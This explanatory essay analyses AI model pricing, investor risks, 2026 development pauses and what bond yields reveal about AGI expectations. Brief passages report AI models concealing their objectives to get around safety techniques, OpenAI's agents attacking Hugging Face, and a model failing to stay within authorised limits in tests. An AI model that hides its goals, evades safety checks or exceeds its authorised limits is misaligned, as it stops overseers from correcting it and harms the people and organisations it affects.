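Some customers are already using more AI without paying more for it. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase sends work to cheaper models when they are good enough, and its chief executive says this has kept AI spending roughly flat as token use has risen (Frawley, 2026, *The commoditization of AI models and compute*). On OpenRouter, another service for reaching many models, traffic has risen to around 250 trillion tokens a month, but revenue per token has fallen by about 60% as customers switch to cheaper tokens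 (Sacra, *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*).

### Why the best models still earn most of the money

Customers have moved a large amount of work to open models but still spend most of their money on closed ones. The table combines four months of Vercel's data. The June figures come from Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index July 2026* (2026), and the September figures come from Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter.

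| Month in 2026 | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending | Anthropic's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 29% | Under 4% | 61% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 65% |
| August | 56% | 14% | 64% |
| September | Over 71% | About 23% | Not given |

In July, Anthropic collected 65% of spending with 30% of the tokens, and its tokens cost 4.4 times as much on average as everyone else's. In coding, the largest use, it collected more than 80% of spending.

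The August shares and that month's 23.2% fall in the average price suggest that the average closed token cost about as much as it had in July. The overall average fell mostly because customers moved work to open models, whose tokens cost about an eighth as much. This is a rough calculation, and Vercel sometimes revises its method. Sellers of closed models were losing share, but the market was growing so fast that spending on their models still rose by about 30% in July.

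Customers may pay so much more because a failed attempt is expensive. PitchBook argues that buyers want completed work, and that they can tell almost nothing about a task's cost from the price of a token. For example, suppose checking each attempt at a task takes $10 of an employee's time. With a model that charges $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time, a success costs $22 on average. With a model that charges $5 and succeeds 90% of the time, a success costs about $16.70, even though the model's price is five times as high.

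But the premium can disappear quickly. If the cheap model improves until it succeeds 80% of the time, a success with it costs $13.75, and every customer with this task should switch. To keep them, the developer of the expensive model would have to cut the price of an unchanged product from $5 to less than $2.40.

Something like this may have happened to Fable 5. Its share of spending on the gateway fell from 13.2% to 4.9% in August, while Opus 5's share rose to 22.5%. The Financial Times reported the same month that Anthropic's best model was struggling to attract users (cited in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*). A better model can still bring in a lot of money, though. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had jumped 35% in the quarter to date, helped by the launch of GPT-5.6. Within two days of its arrival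 on the gateway, Astra had a third of all spending on OpenAI models, despite costing twice as much as Sol.

There is clearly a market for the best model, but it is unclear how much work needs it. Dubach compares the situation to American steel. In the 1960s, small, cheap mills began making rebar, the lowest-quality product. The big steel companies willingly gave up rebar, which earned them little, and their average profit improved. The small mills then moved on to structural steel and sheet metal, until the big companies had no product left to retreat to. Nucor, which had started with small mills, became the largest American steelmaker, and U.S. Steel eventually accepted a takeover by Japan's Nippon Steel.

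There are some signs of this pattern in AI. Until June, open models handled a lot of volume but earned hardly any money. Then Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2, which cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models, began taking a meaningful share of the work closed models used to handle. They accounted for nearly all the increase in open models' share of spending in July. Anthropic had no low-priced model to fall back on, since its cheapest cost about two thirds of the gateway's average price, compared with a sixth for OpenAI's cheapest.

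The comparison isn't perfect, because the quality of steel a building needs doesn't rise every year, whereas customers may keep finding harder work for the newest models. If they do, needs at the top of the market could rise as fast as the models at the bottom improve. The closed models' large share of spending suggests this has been partly true so far, but that share fell from over 96% to about 77% in three months.

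### Scarce compute and the cost of leaving

Capacity shortages discourage price wars. Bertrand's argument only works if the company that cuts its price can serve everyone who wants to buy, and Anthropic couldn't in 2026. If it had halved its price, it would have attracted customers it had no capacity for and earned half as much from the ones it already served.

Anthropic blames the fall in its third-quarter margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term compute, according to Sacra. Part of the benefit of high prices therefore went to the owners of the chips.

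This protection may end just as developers' largest bills come due. If the capacity they have ordered for the coming years arrives at the same time and demand disappoints, each will have idle chips and a reason to cut prices. Frawley notes an unconfirmed report that Meta has explored selling spare compute to outsiders, which may be an early sign of overbuilding or a sensible use of spare machines.

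High switching costs would protect developers better, but they are hard to find. Dubach thinks that only custom versions of a model, which customers can't take elsewhere, create real lock-in, and that few customers have them. Large companies do have to check a new supplier's security and terms and retest the software they built around the old model, which a software team on Vercel's gateway avoids. Even so, Microsoft has explored using DeepSeek's models for parts of its Copilot assistant, according to another unconfirmed report that Frawley cites.

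Profits don't always fall when prices do. Amazon's cloud business has cut its prices 134 times since 2006, and its operating margin reached a record 39.5% in early 2025. Apple earns at least 80% of the world's smartphone profits on about a fifth of the sales. Dubach accepts both examples but doubts that model developers can copy them, since both companies built products that are hard to leave. ChatGPT may come closest to doing so, because it has hundreds of millions of weekly users and most of them probably don't follow benchmark scores.

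Anthropic has less of this protection than OpenAI because it relies heavily on business customers. In April it passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time, according to Ramp data in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Businesses pay more than consumers, but their finance departments question the bill. Uber reportedly used up its annual AI budget in a few months.

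### Whether short timelines make this better or worse

Faster AI progress makes models obsolete sooner, so developers have a harder time recovering the cost of each one. It could also put one developer so far ahead that price competition stops. The outcome depends on whether its competitors speed up too.

Dubach argues in *Is AI Really Eating the World?* that even artificial general intelligence (AGI) could face price competition. He doubts that AGI will arrive by 2028, but thinks that if it does, several companies will probably reach it at about the same time. They would then compete on price, and most of the benefit would go to the engineering firms, drug companies and retailers that use the technology. He notes that past leads were short. OpenAI's GPT-4 had a substantial lead when it came out in March 2023, but Claude 2 was comparable within six months, and several models were comparable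 within a year. He therefore doubts that one company could get far enough ahead to lock in its dominance.

That record comes from a time when people did almost all the research. The table shows how a hypothetical four-month lead could change over the next year if AI doubled the speed of research at some or all of the companies. Leads are in months of progress at today's pace.

| Who speeds up | Leader's advantage after a year | Time followers need to catch up |
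|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 months of progress | 4 months |
| Everyone doubles | 4 months of progress | 2 months |
| The leader doubles, and followers can copy any model within four months | 8 months of progress | 4 months |
| Only the leader doubles, and nobody can copy it | 16 months of progress | 16 months |

If every developer doubles its pace, the leader's model is no further ahead than before, and rivals match it in half the time. The $10 billion model in the payback example would earn $2.5 billion before its price fell. Each developer would also need new models twice as often. AI might make those models cheaper to design, but the experiments would still use a lot of compute. Recovering the cost of a model would therefore be harder on this kind of short timeline than on a long one.

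The leader does better if it doubles its speed while followers still take four months to copy each model. Its four-month lead then amounts to eight months of progress at the old pace, and customers should pay more for a larger lead even if it lasts no longer. Copying is easier than inventing because followers can study what worked and train their own models on the leader's answers. The leader could prevent some of this by keeping its best model to itself, but it would then have to make money from it another way, such as by using it for research or to run its own businesses.

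Price competition would end only if the leader sped up alone and nobody could copy it. In the valuation example, a developer with a three-year timeline needed a lead of about twenty months to be worth funding. If it started four months ahead and it alone sped up, it would reach that lead after sixteen months.

METR found that Anthropic had roughly doubled its speed, while OpenAI's own data showed only a small increase. The difference is so far only weak evidence that this has begun. If Tadepalli is right, a good part of the speed-up came from extra research compute, which rivals can also buy. Anthropic also lost ground to its rivals in the third quarter, shortly before METR published its estimate. Its position has since improved, and Opus 5.5 was the top model by spending on Vercel's gateway in October, the model's first full month.

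If open models fell much more than four months behind and customers spent a smaller share of their money on them, that would be better evidence that one developer was pulling away. Through September, the share spent on open models was still rising.

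## Catastrophe, pauses, state control and contract terms as risks to investors

A developer that pulled far ahead of its rivals would escape price competition, but its investors might still not get paid. Its models could cause a disaster, a government could take it over or tax away its profits, or the company could decide to stop developing AI. Most of these risks grow as AI becomes more powerful, so an investor who expects general AI soon has more reason to worry about them than one who expects only modest improvements in chatbots.

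### What Anthropic told buyers

Anthropic spent 93 pages of its S-1 on risks, compared with 38 in SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or let it operate with great autonomy. It also warned that its models have become better at getting around certain safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The models also do a growing share of Anthropic's safety research, which a misbehaving model could undermine.

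Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger, since it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most problems of controlling AI as ordinary ones. The State of AI had predicted something like this. Securities law treats financial loss as the worst thing an investor can suffer, so lawyers tend to describe a danger to humanity as a risk of regulation, reputational damage and lawsuits. The prediction was about half right, because Anthropic named the danger to humanity but described its consequences mostly as harm to the business.

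In November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it may "imminently meet" its own definition of sharply accelerated AI-driven progress. It added that no existing model had met that definition and that it was still evaluating the data, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. It also admitted that it had sometimes been slow to notice when model development sped up. For now, it doesn't expect Claude to be able to design and build new frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight.

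The amendment is consistent with METR's estimate that Anthropic had roughly doubled its speed, but it isn't independent confirmation, because Anthropic wrote the definition and does the measuring. Companies also tend to over-disclose in an S-1. Crossing the threshold would be mixed news for investors, because it would make an early arrival date more likely but also give Anthropic a reason to slow down.

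### Why investors might ignore extinction

The Business Times' argument for buying Anthropic's shares, that nothing will matter if the worst fears come true, is easier to test with a little algebra. If x is the chance of extinction, an investor's expected utility (economists' term for how well off she expects to be) is

(1 − x) × U(survival) + x × U(extinction)

Shares, bonds and cash are all worthless after extinction, so her choice between them affects only U(survival). A higher x shrinks the first term but doesn't change which portfolio makes it largest, so the argument is correct about that choice.

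It doesn't cover disasters that humanity survives or governments taking the gains. The table uses invented numbers for someone who puts $100 into AI shares. The same $100 in bonds would become $125 in every outcome except extinction.

| Outcome | $100 of AI shares becomes | Chance, calm investor | Chance, worried investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Nothing | 10% | 20% |
| A disaster that ruins the developer | Nothing | 10% | 20% |
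| A government takes most of the gains | $60 | 15% | 25% |
| AI disappoints | $40 | 35% | 20% |
| AI succeeds and shareholders keep the gains | $400 | 30% | 15% |

If humanity survives, the calm investor's shares are worth $159 on average, so she prefers them to bonds. That stays true if she raises the chance of extinction to 50% and shrinks the other chances in proportion. The worried investor's shares are worth only $104 on the same basis, so she should buy bonds, and the risk of extinction doesn't affect that choice. Either investor would overvalue the shares if she ignored the smaller disasters and the government as well as extinction. The calm investor, for example, would value them at $206 instead of $159.

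Whatever makes extinction more likely probably also makes the outcomes in the second and third rows more likely. Models that hide their objectives could ruin their developer long before they threatened everyone, and a frightened government might seize the company. An investor should therefore pay attention to evidence that extinction has become more likely, even though she can ignore extinction itself.

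The argument also fails for someone choosing between investing her money and spending it now, because she can still enjoy what she buys before a catastrophe. Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. If the catastrophe would come on the day general AI arrived, the developer in the earlier example, three years from arrival, would be worth $54 billion at a 10% chance or $37 billion at 25%, instead of $65 billion. It would still be worth funding.

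The algebra also treats x as fixed. Someone who buys listed shares from another shareholder gives the company no money and hardly affects x, but a large investor who supplies new money might change it. Suppose a $10 billion investment raised the chance of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point. The investor's own risk of death would rise by one in ten thousand, which she might accept for a large enough profit, but the expected number of deaths worldwide would rise by about 800,000. So even when the argument correctly identifies what serves the investor's own interests, it can be a very bad guide to what she should do.

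### Damages that nobody can insure

A developer could also owe more in damages than it can insure. According to CBS News, Anthropic says the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If there were a 1% chance each year of an accident that cost $1 trillion, a fair premium would be $10 billion a year, or about 15% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Without insurance, shareholders carry that risk.

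Shareholders bear only part of the risk of a catastrophe, because they can't lose more than they put in. If an accident caused $3 trillion of harm, a company worth $1.61 trillion could pay for at most 54% of it, and its lenders, the victims and taxpayers would bear the rest. When Anthropic was worth $61.5 billion, its shareholders would have borne at most 2% of the same harm. A higher valuation therefore gives shareholders a stronger financial reason to care about safety.

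An accident at one company can also hurt the others. Anthropic warns that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could lead to a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses". Investors can't avoid this risk by owning shares in every developer, though doing so protects them against picking the wrong winner.

### Retaliation, seizure and taxes

Anthropic has already lost business because of politics. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology after it refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, designated the company a supply-chain risk. The department suggested that it could use the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over private industry, to make Anthropic drop these limits, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s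 Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026). A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and the company has asked the full court to rehear the case.

Anthropic says that keeping the limits has cost it revenue, and that the dispute could make customers delay purchases or demand extra contract protections however the case ends. It also expects its views on AI safety to attract "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. The retaliation it lists includes investigations, selective enforcement, poor treatment in government purchasing and visa decisions that affect its staff, according to Politico, as cited in Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο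 και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*.

Investors evidently thought these costs were bearable. They valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, three months after Trump's order.

Investors would lose more if the government seized the company. The US government can take private property, including shares, if it pays "just compensation". *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) gives the example of a company with 100 million shares trading at $2, which the government could buy for $200 million. Porcaro thinks the government might be able to take Anthropic for far less than the $1.4 trillion valuation the company was targeting in its IPO.

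Courts usually base compensation on market value at the time of the seizure. A shareholder would then lose the chance of a much higher price later, which is what investors who believe in short timelines are paying for. She could also lose about 40% of her investment if she bought at the IPO price of $83, a quarrel with the government pushed the shares to $50, and the government then took them at that price. Courts try to disregard any part of a fall that the seizure itself caused, but she would have to show how large that part was.

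Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues for nationalizing the companies if they fail and turning them into publicly controlled national laboratories. Shareholders would have little left to lose by then. If the government instead took over shortly before general AI arrived, shareholders would lose all the gains they expected from it, and a government that believed in short timelines would have the strongest motive to act at that point.

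A government could tax a developer's profits instead of taking control of the company. Anthropic lists AI-specific taxes among its risks, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. In the valuation example, an extra 59% tax on the prize would wipe out the developer's value if arrival is three years away, and a 20% tax would do so if it is five years away. This assumes that the developer can't deduct its earlier losses. The developer could bear a higher tax if arrival is early, but enormous profits that appear suddenly are also more likely to be taxed.

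### Contracts that change when AGI arrives

OpenAI used to warn investors about this uncertainty in its terms. When it set up a for-profit arm in 2019, it advised them to think of their money as something like a donation, because it would be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". It also capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything beyond that going to its nonprofit parent.

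If investors' returns are capped, a tiny chance of an enormous prize doesn't justify paying any price, however high. Under a cap of 100 times the investment, someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, even if AGI turned out to be worth a quadrillion dollars. At a 15% discount rate, she would need at least a 1.5% chance of the full payout to break even if it came in three years, and a 4% chance if it came in ten.

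The structure became an obstacle to fundraising. In 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to put up to $40 billion into OpenAI, but said the amount could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. In October 2025 OpenAI became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no caps. SoftBank's condition is good evidence that such terms cost a developer money, although SoftBank may have cared as much about the nonprofit's control as about the caps.

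Microsoft had a different problem. Its original licence to OpenAI's technology didn't cover AGI, and OpenAI's board could decide when the company had reached it. Microsoft's rights could therefore have ended at the moment its investment succeeded. The October 2025 agreement changed this in several ways:

- An independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim that OpenAI had reached AGI.
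- Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032, even after AGI.
- Its rights to OpenAI's research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI.
- OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.

The last term still gave OpenAI a financial reason to announce AGI early. The companies revised the deal again in April 2026, so that the payments, subject to a total cap, run through 2030 regardless of technological progress. Microsoft's licence still lasts through 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

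These revisions reversed the effect of short timelines on Microsoft. Under the original terms, an early AGI could have ended Microsoft's rights early. Under the new terms, Microsoft has about three years to use AGI under its licence if AGI arrives in late 2029, but the licence will already have expired if AGI arrives in 2036.

### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's shareholders have a claim on its profits but little say in how it pursues them. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance their financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the responsible development of AI, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026). A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake, can elect and remove a majority of the board. The trust's appointees have held a majority of board seats since April 2026, according to Kingston, a business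 ethics professor.

The seven founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on other matters put to shareholders. Public shareholders have 49.9% at most, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. UA.News reports that the founders' voting power doesn't depend on how much of the company they own and that selling new shares can't dilute it. Strategic business partners mostly hold shares without votes. The founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz, who thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

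Outside shareholders therefore couldn't make Anthropic pause or stop it from pausing. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of the company's public benefit status. The founders do have money at stake, since their ordinary shares, including some stock options, were worth about $140 billion at the IPO price.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* considers five things that might make a listed developer hold back: its own safety policy, its customers, its compute suppliers, its public shareholders and a trust like Anthropic's. It argues that the first four have already failed or never had the power to restrain a developer. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its safety policy's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

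### What a pause would cost

In this scenario, every developer stops for a year, so general AI arrives in four years instead of three. If the example developer could also stop spending, its value would fall from $65 billion to $56 billion, solely because of the delay. If it still had to spend $20 billion that year, its value would fall to $39 billion. Long compute contracts make the second case more realistic. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning that slower growth could raise its risk of default.

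A developer that paused alone could lose more value. If a year's pause cut its chance of winning from 10% to 5%, while rivals kept to the three-year date, its value would fall to $9 billion. If its chance fell below about 4%, it would not be worth funding.

A short pause in training might cost very little. Anthropic could shift some research compute to serving customers and might even earn more for a few weeks. In a longer pause, it could also drop most of its SpaceX contract, which will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity. But Anthropic depends on new models for most of its revenue, so a year-long pause would probably hurt sales badly.

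### The pauses of 2026

Developers slowed down several times in 2026. For two weeks in August, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) meant to prepare its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it described in *Path to Astra* (2026). After another incident on 20 September, OpenAI paused more of its work on its most capable models. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks that summer.

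On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally, but Mowshowitz interprets the S-1 to mean that the other measures must apply to the whole industry. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that Anthropic proposed a coordinated slowdown in June, days after filing confidentially to go public. Critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous.

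None of this visibly hurt either company's fundraising. The day after the report about GPT-6.1 Astra, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Anthropic's shares rose on their first day of trading, two months after Amodei's essay. Investors' expected valuation for Anthropic fell in the autumn, but the company's slower revenue growth is a more likely reason than the essay.

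This evidence is fairly weak. A company that seeks money may not raise it, and the pauses lasted only weeks, so they should have done less harm than longer ones would. Neither company has clearly fallen a model generation behind by choosing to wait. Investors may also have read the pauses as a sign that the models were unusually powerful, which would have offset some of their concern.

OpenAI's disappointing autumn revenue is the closest thing to a visible cost of the pause. Reports blamed a poorly received model, and OpenAI had just shelved the one that might have replaced it. If the pause did contribute, investors would notice it as lost sales.

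## What interest rates and share prices reveal about investors' expectations

The valuation and racing formulas both need an arrival date, but few investors publicly say what date they expect, and some who do may be biased because they have shares to sell. Economists have therefore tried to infer investors' timelines from market prices, starting with interest rates.

### Why a short timeline should raise interest rates

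People who expect AI to make them much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. People who fear extinction also have less reason to save, because they may not live to spend the money. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that either belief should produce high long-term real interest rates, since rates rise when people save less or borrow more.

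For the growth case they use a standard equation called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g / σ

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the yearly growth of consumption, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and σ measures how readily they shift spending between years when interest rates change. If σ is 1 and ρ is 1%, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%, which is near the normal level in rich countries. Growth of 30% a year, the paper's threshold for transformative AI that goes well, gives 31%. Most estimates of σ lie between 0.2 and 2, and even at 2, growth of 30% would give a rate of 16%. Extinction risk raises ρ, so a 5% chance of extinction each year would add about five percentage points to the interest rate.

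Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked government bonds to test whether growth and interest rates move together. Payments on these bonds rise with prices, so their yields measure the real interest rate fairly directly. In data starting in 1985 for the UK, 1991 for Canada, 1995 for Australia and 1999 for the US, higher real rates tended to come before periods of higher growth. They found a similar link in survey forecasts covering 89 countries, and in a test that used news about patents as a source of surprise changes in expected growth. The link looks real, but all the evidence comes from growth of a few percent a year, so applying it to 30% annual growth is a long extrapolation.

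The paper recommends watching real interest rates as a way to forecast AI. It grew out of an online post in which Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely over that period or financial markets were radically underestimating it.

### How much belief the test can detect

The more likely investors think transformative AI is, the higher the interest rates they should require. A bond is useless to its owner if, before it pays out, AI kills everyone or makes everyone so rich that money hardly matters. If investors put the chance of that at p and the bond pays out in h years, its yield has to rise by about −ln(1 − p) / h to compensate them.

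| Chance that the payout becomes useless before it arrives | Rise in the 10-year real rate | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 point |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

A 10% chance of transformation over thirty years would raise the interest rate by less than the yield on ordinary ten-year US Treasury bonds rose in September 2026. The test can therefore show that investors aren't confident of transformation soon, but not whether they put the chance at 10% or zero.

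At the end of that month, the ten-year yield was 5.29% before inflation, by Damodaran's figures. If investors expected inflation of 2.5% a year, the real rate was about 2.8%. It would be 3.3% if they expected 2% inflation, and 2.3% if they expected 3%. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) gives a lower real rate of 1.6% for thirty-year US bonds in May 2023, though bonds of different lengths aren't strictly comparable. If the real rate would be 2% without AI, and hopes and fears about AI explain all of the other 0.8 points, then investors would be putting the chance of transformation within ten years at about 8%.

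The AI Futures Project's forecasters put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Someone who agreed and expected either abundance or disaster to follow within the decade would want roughly 4 to 10 extra percentage points of interest on a ten-year bond. Bond buyers as a group clearly don't hold both of these views.

Even the 8% is probably too high, because real rates also rise when governments borrow more, when central banks tighten policy, and when lenders demand extra interest on long bonds because they are unsure about future rates. Inflation-linked bonds are also harder to sell than ordinary ones, which adds to their yield. AI could push rates up without anyone expecting AGI, since companies that borrow hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres compete with other borrowers.

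Low rates are also weaker evidence against transformation than the simple equation suggests. Uncertainty about growth lowers rates, because people save more when they fear a bad outcome. With σ at 1, it lowers the real rate by half the variance of growth, so a standard deviation of 20 percentage points would reduce the rate by 2 points.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes the deeper objection that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues concede a version of this. If growth brings new goods that people badly want, such as a cure for ageing, an extra dollar could stay valuable however rich people become, so they would keep saving and rates might not rise. The same happens if people care only about how their spending compares with everyone else's. The prospect of extinction should raise rates in either case.

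### Bond yields around model releases

Many things besides AI affect the level of interest rates, so Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at how yields changed around news about AI. The July 2026 version of the paper uses 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. It tracks US government bond yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after, and also over a shorter window of 15 days on either side.

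Long-term yields fell. The average decline was more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, it began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, and it lasted for about six weeks. An early start is plausible, since outside testers had some of the models in advance. Yields on inflation-linked bonds fell too, so investors weren't only lowering their inflation forecasts. (A bond's yield falls when its price rises. MIT Sloan reports of an earlier version, which covered 15 releases, that bond prices fell, but this is the wrong way round.)

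Andrews and Farboodi also checked how the forecast date for general AI changed around each release. They used the median forecast on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events. The date moved closer around 17 releases and further away around 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 releases where it moved closer.

With so few events, chance could easily produce a pattern. To check, Andrews and Farboodi drew random dates from the same calendar years 5,000 times and compared the results. After they corrected for having tested many bonds, the probability of a result as extreme as theirs for all 30 releases was about 4% with the shorter window and 13% with the longer one. For the 17 "faster" releases, it was 0.7% and 4%. The result also held, though more weakly, when they dropped any one release or controlled for economic news.

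The main weakness is that the windows overlap. Sixteen of the 30 dates fall in 2025, and the 30 windows of 61 trading days each fall within a period of roughly 800 trading days, so an average day belongs to more than two windows. A regression can separate the overlapping effects only if each release has about the same effect. The ten-year yield also rose by half a percentage point in the month OpenAI released Astra, the opposite of the pattern, though one month proves little.

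If the decline in yields is real, its meaning is unclear. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) reproduces the abstract of the first version, which covered 2023 and 2024, under the answer "No". In the simplest model, falling yields do mean that investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, whether disaster or abundance. In that model, the average release would have lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points.

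These effects are hard to believe when added up over 30 releases. Investors would have had to cut either their forecast of annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points, which is most of the growth Americans are used to, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 2.9 points. The second would mean they started with at least a 25% chance of such an outcome within a decade. It would also be odd for faster AI progress to make people expect less growth.

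Other explanations allow investors to be optimistic about AI:

- AI may move income from workers to shareholders. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, the people who buy safe bonds expect to become poorer even though the economy grows faster, so they save more.
- The gains may go mostly to rich households, which save a large share of any extra income and have to put it somewhere. Ricardo Caballero's model of an AI boom works this way.
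- Faster growth would bring in more tax and make US government debt safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, favour this reading.
- AI may make the future more uncertain, and people save more when they are worried. This is part of the explanation in PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, which expects AI to be good for bonds over the medium term.

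Andrews and Farboodi have some evidence against the last two. The cost of insuring US government debt against default didn't change much around releases, though it should have fallen if the debt had become safer. In their simple model, changes in uncertainty explain very little of the fall in yields.

A follow-up study fits the two explanations about who gains. According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones. Open models may spread the gains beyond a few companies' shareholders, so that ordinary savers also expect to become richer. Nobody has shown that this explains the result, and other differences between the two kinds of release could be responsible.

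Andrews and Farboodi now conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, because a new chatbot would not otherwise move government bond prices. This seems right if the statistical result holds up, but the result would show only that investors are paying attention, not that they expect AGI by a particular date.

For developers, whether AI news raises or lowers interest rates matters more than why. A short timeline could hurt fundraising by raising the rate at which investors discount future profits, but so far there is no sign that AI news has done this. If interest rates fell by 0.1 percentage points and investors lowered the discount rate they use for developers by the same amount, a payoff ten years away would be worth about 0.9% more today.

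### AI shares as insurance

A high price for AI shares need not mean that buyers expect high profits, although share prices look like a more direct measure of faith in AI than interest rates. In *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, presents a model in which people buy AI shares to protect themselves against AI.

In the model, there is a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden jump in what AI can do. When one happens, total consumption rises by 50%, but the typical investor's share of it halves because AI has taken over work she used to be paid for. She therefore consumes 25% less. AI companies' share of all public companies' dividends rises from 15% to 32%, so AI shares pay the most when she most needs the money.

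Chen assumes that people are quite risk-averse, so a dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to an investor after the singularity as before. In an example with invented payoffs, the investor can choose between two shares, and the chance of the singularity is 10%.

| | Payoff without a singularity | Payoff with one | Average payoff | What she would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary share | $104 | $64 | $100 | $94 |
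| AI share | $90 | $190 | $100 | $116 |

Both shares pay $100 on average, and a bond that always paid $100 would cost her $100. She pays 24% more for the AI share because it pays most when she has lost part of her income. She would still prefer the AI share even if its average payoff were 15% lower. An investor can therefore push up the price of AI companies while expecting them to earn less than other companies.

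In Chen's own calculation, a 1% yearly chance of a singularity roughly doubles the price of AI shares relative to their dividends, compared with other shares. Extinction risk shrinks the premium, because shares don't insure anyone against extinction. Most of the numbers are assumptions, and Claude wrote everything in the paper except the preface, where Chen warns that one proposition is wrong as stated. (It concerns decisions to block AI development, not prices.)

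The premium also depends on ordinary investors being unable to buy the companies that would gain the most, which are still privately held, so they compete for listed shares instead. If they could buy the private companies too, most of the premium would disappear. Anthropic's listing was a step in that direction, so Chen's theory suggests that the premium on older AI shares should shrink as developers go public. *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (WGCU, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology companies, had fallen more than 11% between early October and Anthropic's debut. The fall fits the theory, but fears about debt and overspending explain it at least as well.

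Chen's mechanism is probably real but small. The people who most need this insurance live on their wages and own few shares, while the rich, who own most shares, depend less on their salaries. Andrews and Farboodi also found no consistent movement in Nvidia's share price around model releases beyond its usual upward trend, even though demand for insurance should have jumped when the danger seemed closer.

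### What the developers' own prices implied

Another approach is to estimate what a frontier developer would be worth if investors expected AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did this in 2023, as part of an argument that AGI able to do most human work at human cost had less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2043. They assumed that such AI would be worth $100 trillion a year, and that Anthropic had a 10% chance of capturing 10% of that for ten years, which would make the company worth $10 trillion. Investors had just valued it at about $4 billion, less than a thousandth as much, so they evidently didn't expect it to build AGI and profit from it.

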